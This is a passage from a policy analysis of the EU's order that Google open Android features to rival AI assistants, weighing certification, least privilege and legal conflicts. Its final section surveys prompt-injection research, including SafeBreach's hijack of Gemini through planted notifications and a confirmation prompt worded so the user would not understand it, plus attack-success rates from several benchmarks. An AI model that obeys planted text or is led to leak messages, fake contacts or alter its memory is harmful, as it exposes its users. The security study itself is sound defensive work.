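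The opposing argument is that Google would be policing assistants that compete with its own. In its 2025 decision on Apple, the Commission wrote that "absent verifiability, the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power", and a Wolters Kluwer analysis applies this concern to the Android scheme. The analysis compares certification with Notarization, Apple's check on apps from outside its own store, which the Commission is examining for possible non-compliance. It also compares the suspension power with Play Protect, Google's malware scanner, which has flagged harmless apps by mistake.

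Google has more to lose from admitting a dangerous assistant, which damages Android's reputation, than from refusing a safe one, which hurts the rival and may gain Gemini a user. Google would therefore tend to refuse too often even if everybody on its security team acted in good faith. An outside certifier that depends on applicants' fees is tempted to approve too often.

Google's reasons also support different powers. Data on how an assistant behaves on real phones exists only once people are using it, which is a reason to let Google suspend an assistant quickly, and the measures already give it an emergency power. Threat intelligence helps when deciding whether to admit an assistant, since Google might recognise a developer it has previously banned under another name, but it could pass that warning to the certifier. Accountability is harder to transfer, because users will blame Google for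 a disaster caused by an assistant even if Google never examined it.

Google has another argument that it doesn't make in its post. On the same day, the Commission ordered Google to share search data with competitors but let it assess beforehand whether sharing with a specific company poses serious cyber security and data protection risks, according to the European Commission's press release. So the Commission accepts that Google may judge an individual rival on security grounds. The two cases differ in that Google can suspend an assistant but can't recall search data it has shared. Even so, suspending an assistant wouldn't recover private chats it has already copied.

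Google's proposal would reduce the testing companies' reports to advice, so by signing the post they seem to have asked for less authority for their own industry. That makes their support more credible than if they had asked for the deciding vote. The proposal would also leave Google responsible for a bad decision, which a testing company might well prefer.

### Whether phone makers' present vetting is better

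Google says that assistants "already safely access Android's capabilities", partly because manufacturers run their own checks, and that the order removes those checks. The August post describes the arrangement as partnerships between manufacturers and AI developers. Google therefore regards Android as already open, and Euronews summarises its argument on appeal the same way.

Partnerships have advantages that a four-week certification does not provide. A manufacturer that builds an assistant into its phones knows its partner, can write security duties into a contract and can test the product on its own hardware for as long as it likes. Partnerships also keep the number of deeply integrated assistants small, so attackers have fewer products to examine for weaknesses.

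But the word "safely" is a claim about results, and Google does not say in its statement what manufacturers test or how many developers they have turned away. Manufacturers also choose partners for commercial reasons, so they may reject a secure assistant because its developer is too small, or accept a less secure one because it brings in money. Even a good contract would not stop a model from following an instruction in a calendar invitation.

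Bruegel objects on economic grounds that people generally carry one phone, so an AI company that can't get onto that phone can't serve its owner, however good its product is. Whoever controls the phone can therefore choose which assistants its owner can use fully. The European Commission similarly distinguishes assistants that come with a phone from "user-installed AI assistants", which the system blocks from many of these features. Vetting by manufacturers doesn't help a user whose phone manufacturer has no deal with the developer of the assistant she wants.

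Apple proposes another alternative, a "trusted OS agent". Tern would send a request in ordinary language, such as "find the evenings when these two friends are free", to an agent built into the operating system. That agent would work out which data the request needed, leave out anything especially sensitive, check the proposed action, ask Ines to confirm where appropriate and carry it out. Tern would receive only the result and would never see the screen or press a button itself.

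This would address data minimisation far more directly than a certificate does, because Tern would not receive the rest of the conversation. But the platform owner's agent would read the friends' messages, so an attacker could try to manipulate that agent instead. Rivals would also depend on a competitor's AI to understand their requests, and if Gemini kept its direct access, they would not have the equal access that Article 6(7) requires. The design would be more persuasive if the platform owner put its own assistant behind the same agent.

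### The integrity exception and the Apple precedent

The underlying question in these disputes is what a gatekeeper may do to protect integrity. The Commission took a strict view in its March 2025 decision on connecting other companies' devices to the iPhone, rejecting security, privacy and mere distrust of outsiders as grounds for restricting access.

According to Wolters Kluwer, which quotes the reasoning, the Commission wrote that Article 6(7) does not limit which beneficiaries, apps, products or use cases may have interoperability with a feature that Apple itself uses. The Commission argued that examining each third party individually would bring back the case-by-case investigation of a gatekeeper's effects on competition that legislators had explicitly rejected. It also said that any integrity measure had to rest on something outsiders could verify.

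Certification for Android does examine each third party individually, but the contradiction may be somewhat narrower than the analysis suggests. A certifier can attack an assistant with malicious messages and record what happens, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Unlike the statement "we don't trust them", the results are evidence that others can check. The conditions on a developer's reputation are much harder to defend with such evidence, because a company can show that it has a procedure for tracking new vulnerabilities without showing that anyone uses it.

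The products also differ because an AI assistant, unlike a pair of headphones, can read a stranger's message and decide to make a payment. If the Commission relies on that difference, it will have to explain why the difference justifies screening for the restricted features but not for a continuous view of the screen.

Apple reads the exception much more broadly. In its view, sandboxing is part of the system's integrity, and an app that can operate other apps breaks "the walls between compartments". On that reading, privacy and fraud risks are also integrity risks. The sandbox would still keep Tern out of other apps' files, but that protects Ines less once Tern can see and press whatever she can.

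No court has decided whether the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) strikes the right balance. In November 2023, Apple asked the General Court to declare the article inapplicable, arguing that the duty was disproportionate and interfered with its right to property. The Free Software Foundation Europe, whose developers need open interfaces to reach people's devices, recounts the case in FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) under a headline announcing that Apple's "attack on interoperability" had failed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court dismissed all of Apple's actions in July 2026, but it ruled the challenge to the interoperability duty inadmissible, without deciding the question of balance. Google's appeal may give the judges an opportunity to decide it.

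Japan's act on smartphone software competition, which took full effect in December 2025, requires Apple and Google to let other companies use operating system functions with the same performance as their own services get. The act lets the two companies depart from this duty for purposes that include cyber security and the protection of users' information and young people, but only if a less restrictive measure would not readily achieve the same purpose.

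The UK has no general duty of this kind. Under a 2024 act, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sets requirements for individual companies, and it designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms in October 2025. A company that breaches a requirement can defend itself by showing that its conduct brings users benefits, which could include better security, and that these outweigh the harm to competition. It must also show that the conduct is indispensable to those benefits and proportionate to them, and that effective competition survives.

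Google would thus need a different argument in each place to refuse an assistant the live screen feed. In Japan, it could rely on users' privacy directly. In the UK, it would weigh the privacy gain against the lost competition. In the EU, on the Commission's 2025 reading, it would have to show that a leak of private chats compromises the integrity of Android or one of its features. All three systems include a test of whether a milder measure would be enough, so the outcomes may differ less than the wording of the rules.

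### Whether the order conflicts with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act requires products with digital elements to "limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces", meaning the points at which an attacker could try to get in. Apple sees a direct conflict with the draft, which would have made Google add such points. Apple also cites the act's requirements to protect the integrity of data and to process only the data a product needs for its purpose. Operating systems also fall into a class of products that face stricter conformity checks.

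DEKRA, which employs at least one of the twelve signatories, describes the conflict between the two acts in a blog post. It says the DMA opens powerful capabilities to outside agents, while the other act "seeks to keep the device's exposure to a minimum". Google executives Kleidermacher and Liderman, who quote the post, add that manufacturers must take care that third-party components do not compromise a product's security.

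The European Commission replies only that the Cyber Resilience Act continues to apply. That is correct, but the Commission doesn't explain what Google should do if the two laws conflict.

The act leaves more room than the critics suggest. Manufacturers must "limit" the attack surface, not "minimise" it, and the act ties its requirements to the manufacturer's assessment of the product's cyber security risks. A phone with no assistant would have the smallest attack surface, yet nobody reads the act as forbidding Gemini. If Google can lawfully give its own assistant these interfaces, opening them to others cannot be unlawful in itself, though each new user of an interface adds risk that Google has to assess and reduce. The duty concerning third-party components covers what a manufacturer builds into its product, which probably excludes an app that Ines installs later.

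A narrower conflict is still possible. Standards bodies are drafting security requirements for operating systems under the act, including requirements for access control and memory isolation. If a final standard required a control that the Commission regarded as discrimination against rivals, Google could face incompatible instructions. Nobody has yet publicly identified such a control, and one of the signatories, Jose Ruiz of Applus+ Laboratories, calls achieving both competition and cyber security "not only possible, but essential".

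Bologa takes a similar position on privacy, arguing that Europe can open phones to rival assistants and still protect users' data because other laws still bind them. This protection depends on regulators enforcing those laws against many more companies than before, some of them small or outside the EU.

### What public agencies have said about agents

Platform owners often quote public agencies, which have no stake in the market for assistants. Apple, for example, quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which wrote in December 2025 that "there's a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated". If that is right, no certifier can honestly declare an assistant immune, and some risk will remain however well the scheme works. The warning applies equally to both Gemini and Tern.

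In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on adopting AI agents. According to Apple's summary, they recommend confining an agent's actions to a restricted space, isolating agents, limiting their privileges while they run, and listing commands that the system will always reject. This supports the platform owners' view that protection should sit outside the model, but the advice does not address whether the platform's owner should also decide which companies may compete.

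The advice also fits some restricted features better than others. A list of rejected commands works well with structured on-device integration, where an assistant requests a named task such as "send a message". With screen automation, the system receives only a tap at a certain place on the screen, so it has to work out that the button there makes a payment before it can reject it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has raised similar concerns about listening. In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, it warned about accidental recording. In Apple's interpretation, the board also thinks that giving more third parties access to the voice channel makes this worse.

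ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, figures in the dispute mostly because others cite it. Google quotes its warning that "security fundamentals matter more than ever in the age of AI", which the Commission could equally cite. The DMA set up a group of regulators, including the European Data Protection Board, to keep it consistent with other laws. In May Apple said it saw no sign that this group had played a meaningful part, or that the Commission had consulted the board or ENISA. The Commission mentions a public consultation and many technical meetings between its own experts and Google's, but neither the board nor ENISA. For the search data decision, by contrast, it cited outside privacy experts and guidelines written with the board. Its claim of "robust safeguards" for the Android measures therefore rests more heavily on its own judgement, though the omission doesn't show that the measures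 are unsafe.

### Claims that evidence could test

Courts will have to decide what "integrity" covers, and no experiment can determine how much danger is worth accepting for a wider choice of assistants. But much of the dispute concerns matters of fact:

- **Consent protects users of the open features.** The Commission relies on this, and Apple denies it. Studies can measure whether people understand what they are allowing and whether they later notice that an app is watching or listening.
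- **Scammers will exploit the opt-out.** This is Google's prediction. The useful comparison is with the accessibility functions and other routes that criminals already use, including how many victims give up at each extra step.
- **A certifier can tell a hardened assistant from a vulnerable one in four weeks.** Researchers can attack assistants that have passed an assessment, adapt after each failure and see how many attacks succeed.
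- **Google would make better admission decisions than an outside certifier.** App stores and earlier certification schemes have records of the harmful products they let in and the harmless ones they kept out.
- **Assistants that phone makers have vetted are safer than those that users install.** Google asserts this without figures. The same attacks on both groups would show whether there is a difference.
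- **Third-party assistants add risk beyond Gemini's.** Google and Apple argue from incentives that they will. A fair test would give Gemini and its rivals the same access and the same hostile messages.
- **Prompt injection will persist whatever developers do.** The British agency thinks this likely. Attack success rates over several generations of models would show whether the problem is shrinking, and how fast.

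## What a certificate can and cannot establish about an AI agent

A certifier can reduce some of the risks from third-party assistants but has no influence over others. A worked example shows the difference. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not estimate how the Android scheme will perform.

### The three routes in numbers

Suppose 1,000 developers apply for a certificate and 20 of them are malicious. If the certifier refuses 95% of the malicious developers and passes 95% of the honest ones, it certifies one malicious developer and 931 honest ones. About 0.1% of the certified developers are then malicious, compared with 2% of the applicants.

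In this example, 49 of the 68 refusals are mistakes, because honest developers far outnumber dishonest ones among the applicants. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, even from a good certifier.

The rate of one assistant in 932 is also a poor guide to the number of victims. The assistant that got through imitated a useful product well enough to convince an examiner, so it may well convince users too. If 50,000 people install it, all of their phones are exposed.

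If an honest, certified assistant yields to 1% of attack attempts, it has about a 63% chance of yielding at least once in 100 independent attempts, because the probability that it resists all of them is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Even a user nobody has singled out can face 100 attempts, since an attacker can send the same message to millions of people. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%.

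Letting users opt out of certification adds a separate risk. If scammers talk 0.1% of 10 million users into opting out, they expose 10,000 phones. The certifier may never have examined the assistants on those phones, so even perfect certification would not reduce that number.

These results come in different units, so adding them up would be meaningless. But it is possible to say which safeguard changes which number.

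| Safeguard | Malicious assistants with a certificate (1) | Chance of a hijack in 100 attempts (63%) | Phones exposed by the opt-out (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better checks on developers | Lower | Little change | No change |
| More attack testing | Little change | Lower, for attacks like those tested | No change |
| Access limited to the task in hand | Same number, less harm | Same chance, less harm | Less harm, if the limits also bind uncertified assistants |
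| A waiting period before an opt-out | No change | No change | Lower |
| Fast suspension | Removes the assistant once somebody notices | Shortens the attack | Unclear whether Google's power reaches these phones |

A stricter certifier is a poor substitute for the other safeguards. If it raises its catch rate to 99% but passes only 80% of honest developers, the expected number of malicious assistants certified falls from 1 to 0.2, while the number of honest companies rejected rises from 49 to 196. If it is stricter only about developers' backgrounds, the 63% and 10,000 figures do not change.

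### What a clean test run proves

Testing is the obvious way to decide whether an assistant is "adequately hardened". Suppose a certifier attacks Tern 300 times and Tern resists every time. If Tern's true failure rate were 1%, it would resist all 300 attacks only about 5% of the time. The certifier can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

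A perfect score over 300 trials cannot rule out a 1% failure rate, and an assistant with that rate, like the one in the example above, has a 63% chance of yielding at least once in 100 attempts. Bringing that chance below 1% requires a failure rate under about 0.01%, which takes roughly 30,000 clean trials to show. Any failures during testing raise the upper bound on the true rate. With five failures in 1,000 trials, the observed rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could still be about 1%.

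The four-week limit doesn't rule out a test of that size. At two minutes a trial, ten simulated phones would complete 30,000 trials in a little over four days. Choosing which attacks to test is harder than finding the time to run them.

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the attacks that users will meet. Testing 300 rewordings of one malicious calendar invitation may give the certifier little more information than testing one. If the certifier instead divides the 300 trials evenly among ten kinds of attack, 30 trials without a failure put an upper bound of only about 10% on the failure rate for each kind. The trials put no bound on the failure rate for kinds of attack that nobody thought to test.

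An attacker who adapts breaks the assumption that attacks are chosen at random. He can install Tern on his own phone and try texts until one works. If 1% of texts work, he will need about 100 tries on average, and 1,000 will almost certainly be enough. He then sends everybody the text that worked, and his success rate on their phones may be close to 100% instead of 1%.

A certifier can also hire testers who adapt their attacks, as real attackers do. If a skilled team spends two weeks attacking Tern and finds nothing, a successful attack probably takes more than two weeks of comparable work. That may deter a criminal who expects to earn little from each victim. But the test doesn't establish a failure rate, and real attackers have far longer than two weeks.

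Google's criteria have to be transparent, but a developer who knows the exact attacks used in the test can train its model to resist those and little else. The certifier could publish what it measures and keep the attack texts secret. Google's draft terms should show whether it considers that transparent enough.

Ashwini Rao, an expert quoted by Kleidermacher and Liderman, points out that AI agents are not deterministic, so the same input can produce different behaviour, and that methods for verifying such systems are still evolving. Testers can manage the randomness itself by repeating each attack many times and counting how often it succeeds, but they have no complete list of attacks to sample from.

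Testing is even weaker against a malicious developer, who can have the assistant behave perfectly for four weeks and start copying messages in the fifth. In the worked example, a catch rate of 95% would have to come mostly from checks on who the developer is and how its business works.

### When the assistant changes after the test

If a developer changes its model after certification, the direct solution is to test it again. But an assessment can take up to four weeks, so a company that updates its model every month could spend 48 weeks of the year under assessment. Wolters Kluwer notes that the restricted features are also the ones with the most competitive value to a rival. A company that lost access to them during each assessment would therefore have to choose between updating its model and keeping its product working.

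A less costly rule would sort updates by risk. A small change would trigger an automatic repeat of the earlier attacks, which might take hours, and a new underlying model would trigger a full assessment. The rule would depend on developers reporting their changes honestly, and repeating the attacks would catch only old weaknesses that had returned.

An assistant can also gain new powers while its model stays the same, because the European Commission entitles rivals to each function that Google adds to a covered feature for its own use. Suppose Google adds "approve a payment" to structured on-device integration in November. Tern, certified in May, could then start approving payments although no certifier had tested it with that function. If certifiers reassessed Tern after the launch, it would be up to four weeks behind Gemini. They could instead do so before the launch, because Google must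 let developers test the access in advance, including in beta versions. Google would then have to finish new functions at least four weeks before launch, which would delay its own releases.

Some failures will appear only after an assistant is in use, and the proposed remedy for these is monitoring and revocation. How much this helps depends mainly on how quickly it happens. A flaw that attackers exploit on 2,000 more phones each day will affect 20,000 phones if Google suspends the assistant after ten days, and 4,000 if it does so after two.

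Suspending assistants quickly can harm honest rivals. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged 1% of honest assistants each month, it would flag about nine honest ones among the 932 certified assistants, and at most one malicious one. If Google suspended every assistant at the first alarm, it would mostly cut off innocent competitors. This is a reason for the measures to require a "consistent body of evidence". Close monitoring would also show Google how people use its rivals' products.

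Revoking a certificate works only if a banned developer cannot return under another name. FSFE's *DMA* (2026), published a month before the decision, asked the Commission to ensure that developers can use Android's interoperability features without a Google account, a place in the Play Store or any agreement with Google. For the restricted features, though, somebody probably has to know who the developer is. An independent certifier could keep a record of developers' identities, which would meet part of FSFE's concern, but a volunteer project would still have to name a responsible person.

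### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

Tern can leak Ines's private chats only if it has permission both to read messages and to send them. A certifier that examined either permission alone would see little danger.

The five restricted features can be combined in 31 ways, including each feature on its own, and all eleven features can be combined in 2,047 ways. A certifier can avoid testing most of these combinations by testing Tern with every feature switched on, since that is when it can do the most damage.

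That approach misses combinations with other apps. A game on the same phone may have no permission to read messages or make payments, but it can put text on the screen. If Tern reads the text and obeys it, the game's maker has used Tern's powers without applying for a certificate. Security specialists call a program in Tern's position a confused deputy. Both apps might pass an examination separately. In its response to the April draft, Apple cites a 2026 paper by Luca Nannini and colleagues to support this point. They argue that such threats "are not addressable by securing individual agents" and that access control has to be placed where the model cannot bypass it.

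The fix is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task requires, and only until the task ends. For the dinner, Android might let Tern read this week's messages from the two friends, see which of Ines's evenings are free, make one booking and change one setting, after which the access would expire. If one of the messages contained a planted instruction to forward Ines's emails, Tern could not read the emails or send anything, even if its model followed the instruction.

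Least privilege is useful because it doesn't require anyone to predict the attack. It leaves the 63% in the worked example unchanged but limits what a successful hijack can do. It cannot prevent harm within the task, so a planted message might still make Tern book the wrong restaurant.

Apple describes vetting as the way a platform enforces least privilege, by checking before admission that an app's access fits its purpose. That works well for a torch app, but a general assistant's purpose is whatever the user asks next. A check at admission therefore hardly limits its access, and the limits have to be set again for each task. Something also has to work out which access the dinner requires. It is safest to do this from Ines's request alone, before Tern opens any messages, because a stranger's text cannot yet have influenced the decision.

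Gemini's rivals would lose some of their most attractive uses if their access were limited to what each task needs. Answering "What have I forgotten this week?" could require access to almost everything on the phone. Proactive suggestions are even harder to accommodate because they appear before the user has asked for anything, so there is no task by which to limit access. Rivals might also have to ask the user each time they needed more access, which would put them at a disadvantage unless Gemini had to ask too.

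App developers could apply the same principle by sharing their apps' data only with assistants they trust. *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026), a critical commentary on the technology blog Daring Fireball, interprets the measures as ruling this out. On its reading, if the messaging app Slack opened its content to Gemini, it would have to open it to every system-level assistant. The Commission's Q&A refers to data that apps "have chosen to share with other AI assistants", which doesn't make clear whether developers may choose among assistants. If they may not, a cautious developer has to weigh the benefits of working with Gemini against the risk from the least trustworthy assistant that qualifies.

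### Certifiers who compete for clients

Even honest developers have a reason to choose a lenient certifier when they are given a choice. The certifier in the worked example wrongly refuses 49 of 980 honest applicants. A more lenient competitor that passes 99% of them would refuse only about ten, so an honest company would sensibly choose it. If that competitor caught only 80% of malicious applicants and won the whole market, four malicious assistants would get certificates instead of one, even if nobody took a bribe.

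Users would struggle to notice the decline, because four bad assistants among 974 are hard to tell apart from one among 932. A certifier has some reason to be careful, since it has a reputation to protect and Google can refuse to approve a body it considers careless. But it also has a reason to accept new clients too easily, because it collects their fees immediately and any scandal may be years away.

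Having several certifiers also gives a malicious developer several chances. If three certifiers each catch 95% of malicious applicants and their mistakes are independent, a malicious developer who applies to all three has a 14% chance of getting past at least one. About three of the 20 malicious developers would succeed. Certifiers could prevent this by sharing their refusals, but then the 49 honest developers who were wrongly refused would have a refusal on record when they applied elsewhere, so they would need a quick and fair appeal.

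Liability is meant to correct the certifier's incentives. The law could settle in advance who pays for harm, which would address Apple's complaint that outside vetting creates an "accountability vacuum". Suppose a certifier gains 100 extra clients at €20,000 each, or €2 million, by being lenient, but also approves three more malicious assistants that each cause €1 million of harm. Leniency is profitable until the certifier has to pay two-thirds of that harm.

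A certifier in that position would buy insurance and pass on the cost in its fees. It would also be wary of developers with no track record. A large AI company could pay the fees and show a track record, but the ten-person firm in Ghent might not be able to. Assigning applicants to certifiers at random would reduce competition for clients without putting small firms at this disadvantage, though a developer with an unusual product could no longer choose a laboratory that understands it.

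### A standard that Gemini has to meet

Since Gemini must meet the same eligibility conditions as its rivals, its weaknesses limit how strict those conditions can be. Suppose 1% of the attacks in the certifier's test succeed against Gemini. Google is unlikely to set the limit at 0.5%, because that would exclude its own assistant. A certificate would then mean that Tern is about as resistant as Gemini, which may or may not be good enough for a phone with a banking app.

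Google also writes the detailed terms. Wolters Kluwer's analysis calls this "enforced self-regulation", a term from the criminologist John Braithwaite, who proposed in 1982 that companies write their own rules and public authorities enforce them. The Android scheme goes further because Google's rules will also bind its competitors. Even in good faith, Google's engineers may write tests around the dangers they have already solved in Gemini, so a rival with a different but equally safe design could fail.

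Apple rejects the common standard as a "false equivalence". It argues that nobody should have to trust an unknown developer as much as a part of the system that its owner audits continuously. This is a fair point about malicious developers and about how quickly an owner can repair its own product. It is much weaker on hijacking, because whether the attacker's text works does not depend on who owns the assistant.

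An outside standard would remove Google's influence over the pass mark. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the European think-tank network EPICENTER, proposed giving every app ordinary access and requiring certification under the Cyber Resilience Act for deep system access. The Commission's two tiers resemble this proposal, except that Google sets the conditions. But waiting for the act's main requirements would delay rivals by at least four months. Those requirements also cover a product's cyber security in general and may not include in-depth testing for prompt injection.

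If an outside body set a standard that no current assistant could meet, Gemini would lose its deep access and no rival could get it. Daring Fireball considers a related possibility, that Google could reduce Gemini to the privileges of an ordinary app in the EU instead of giving rivals more access, but doubts that the decision permits this. Limiting every assistant to the same lower level of access would be safer, but users would lose functions they already have and rivals would gain nothing.

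### The comparison with the risk already accepted

Supporters of access can reply that all these calculations use the wrong comparison, because Gemini's users already run some of this risk. By this argument, regulators who tolerate that risk should ask only how much more a rival adds.

A rival assistant that resists hijacking better than Gemini can still make a phone less safe if people use it alongside Gemini rather than in place of it. Suppose Gemini yields to 1% of attacks and the rival to 0.5%. If a user replaces Gemini with the rival, her chance of at least one hijack in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 39%. If she keeps both, and both read the same hostile messages, it rises to 78%, assuming that their failures are independent.

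The Commission expects some people to keep several assistants, since from August 2028 different assistants must be able to listen for their wake words at the same time. Google could reduce the added risk by making it easy to switch off Gemini's access when another assistant takes over.

Variety among assistants can also limit how many phones one attack reaches, an advantage that figures for a single phone don't show. If 10 million people use the same assistant, one successful malicious text can work on all their phones. If they divide evenly among ten assistants with different models, the same text may work on only a million. The average loss may be no lower, because attackers then have ten products in which to find a flaw. The benefit shrinks if several of the assistants use the same underlying model.

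People's use of Gemini doesn't show that its risk is acceptable, because it came with many of their phones and few users can have known how often it follows instructions in a stranger's text. A regulator who thought the risk too high would have reason to restrict Gemini as well as its rivals.

The comparison is much less useful for malicious developers and the opt-out. People don't already face a risk closely resembling a malicious assistant that the certifier fails to catch, and they don't need to opt out of certification to use Gemini. Almost all of the 10,000 phones in the worked example therefore count as added risk, except those that the scammers would have taken over by other means.

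## Experiments that attack agents already holding access

No certified assistant is available to attack yet, but Gemini already has most of the access that the Commission is opening to rivals, and researchers have given other agents similar access in laboratories. Most of the published attacks on these systems use prompt injection. These attacks show how easily an outsider can hijack an assistant built by an honest developer, but they provide little evidence about the risk from malicious developers.

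### Gemini and the planted notification

SafeBreach, a security company, first hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations, much as in the team-lunch example. Google's safeguards stopped planted text from immediately triggering an unrelated function, so the researchers planted an instruction that took effect when the user next gave an ordinary reply. This let them open a victim's motorised windows or stream video of the victim over Zoom.

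Google then blocked the delayed instructions too, and SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) reports that when the researchers retried the old method, it failed every time. But Gemini can also read out notifications, and anyone who can send the user a WhatsApp, Slack or text message can put words into one. By trial and error, the researchers worked out that Google's new check probably compared Gemini's last question with the user's answer. So they made Gemini ask for permission in a way the user would not notice or understand, and then ask something harmless. When the user said yes to the harmless question, the check accepted the answer as permission.

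This brought back almost everything that Google had fixed, including the windows and the video. It also made Gemini store false information in its long-term memory, schedule a daily reading of the user's messages, and report messages that a trusted contact had never sent, none of which the first study had achieved. The attacker could fake the contact's messages without knowing the contact's name.

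SafeBreach reported the flaw on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that it had fixed the flaw by improving its content classifier, a separate program that screens text for attacks. The fix ran on Google's servers, and the researchers found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw, according to Jungco (2026), in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

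SafeBreach showed that the new attack was possible but gives no success rate. It attacked a product on sale with Google's own defences switched on, so the result is more relevant to a real phone than most laboratory percentages. Repairs can also be slow. Google needed 89 days, even though it had full control of the assistant and, by SafeBreach's account, gave the problem high priority. Google's classifier protects Gemini, so the makers of Tern would have to build or buy their own.

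The attack also used the confirmation step against Ines. That step protects her only if the question she sees matches what the phone will do, and here the hijacked assistant wrote the question. A confirmation box that Android draws, outside the assistant's control, would be harder to fake.

### Phone agents in the laboratory

The most detailed source on success rates on phones is *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks. It tested six agents on 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps, which ran in emulators, programs that imitate a phone. In each task the user wanted something ordinary, and an attacker's instruction was waiting in a message, a web page, a social media post, a stored file or an outside tool's reply. A program then inspected the phone to see whether, for instance, an email had gone to the attacker, and a language model judged the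 unclear cases.

| Agent | Tasks in which it reached the planted text | Attack success rate | Resisted and finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 124 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 106 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 40.4% | 47.2% |

With roughly 120 tasks per agent, each rate has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is distinct from the rest, but the order of the other five could be chance. The last two agents specialise in operating screens, and the researchers suspect that their rates are lower partly because they are clumsy. In 53 tasks, MAI-UI got lost before it reached the planted text, a kind of protection that disappears as agents improve.

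These agents had no special defences. When the researchers added a standing instruction to distrust whatever appeared in apps, the rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. But in many of the tasks where the instruction stopped the attack, the agent didn't finish what the user had asked it to do. Qwen3.5 resisted the attack but left the user's task unfinished in 20 cases with the instruction, compared with two without it.

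*Not an A11y* (2026) attacked MobileRun, an Android agent, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With Gemma 4, planted notifications succeeded 80% of the time and some kinds of text inside apps 95% of the time. Several of the attacks succeeded less often with Qwen3.6. The published rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 trials for each kind of attack, so the rates are rough.

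*MIRAGE* (2026) tested five phone agents on 1,111 samples of planted user-generated content. All five were vulnerable, and the attack success rate depended more on the app and the attacker's goal than on the model. Attacks succeeded at least 30% of the time in Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, where strangers' posts and listings fill the screen, and less often in WhatsApp, Telegram and Spotify. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that emails and text messages fooled general-purpose agents particularly often. Neither study shows that any one type of app is safe, so a certifier would have to test several.

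In Chen and colleagues' tests, planted text succeeded least often when it arrived in a tool's structured reply, and more often when it appeared in an app. This bears directly on the Commission's restricted features and would favour structured on-device integration over screen automation. However, in the public contest described below, hijacking attempts succeeded more often overall against tool-using agents (4.8%) than against agents that operate a computer's screen (3.1%). It therefore isn't clear that structured integration makes the model harder to fool, and the case for it rests mainly on its shorter list of possible actions.

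### What hundreds of paid volunteers found

Gray Swan, another security company, runs public contests in which people win prizes for hijacking AI agents. This is a form of red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with 22 models and simulated tools.

A later contest focused on indirect attacks, in which the attacker controls only something the agent reads. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt normally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded.

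Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These per-attempt rates make the best models look safer than they are against a persistent attacker. Contestants eventually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its score, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes continued at a fairly steady pace until the end, so the contestants had not run out of ideas.

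Dziemian and colleagues then replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had broken the weakest models hardly ever worked on Opus. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Using different models in different assistants may therefore stop a crude attack from spreading, but an attack good enough to break the best model would probably break several others.

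### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most tests from before 2025 are now history. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both from 2024, planted fixed texts in the replies that simple agents received from their tools, and by the middle of 2025 those texts had stopped working on new models. (Fixed texts still worked on the phone agents in MobileWorldSafety, perhaps because developers had trained their models mostly against attacks in tool replies.)

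A real attacker who fails will change the text and try again. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), using language models to rewrite the attacks. Researchers at Google DeepMind later summarised the result as a rise in success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%. The study also included a contest for human attackers, with ten models, five defences and a bonus for the shortest text that worked.

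The Google DeepMind researchers have since built a stronger attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 copies of a model worked in pairs and shared notes to attack an agent in 100 invented scenarios. Each copy could test 20 texts, so the agent faced up to 320 per scenario. The attacker succeeded if the agent took one specified action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading when the user had asked it to book a tutor.

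Gemini 4 Argon, acting as the attacker, succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90 scenarios and against the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 99 each. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most resistant target, but attacks on it still succeeded in 34 scenarios.

An attacker that learned from its successes did better still. When Gemini 4 Argon started with no list of methods and could not build one, it broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65 scenarios within 150 tries. When it could record what had worked and reuse it in the next scenario, it succeeded in 95. The second figure is probably the better guide, because criminals also record and reuse what works.

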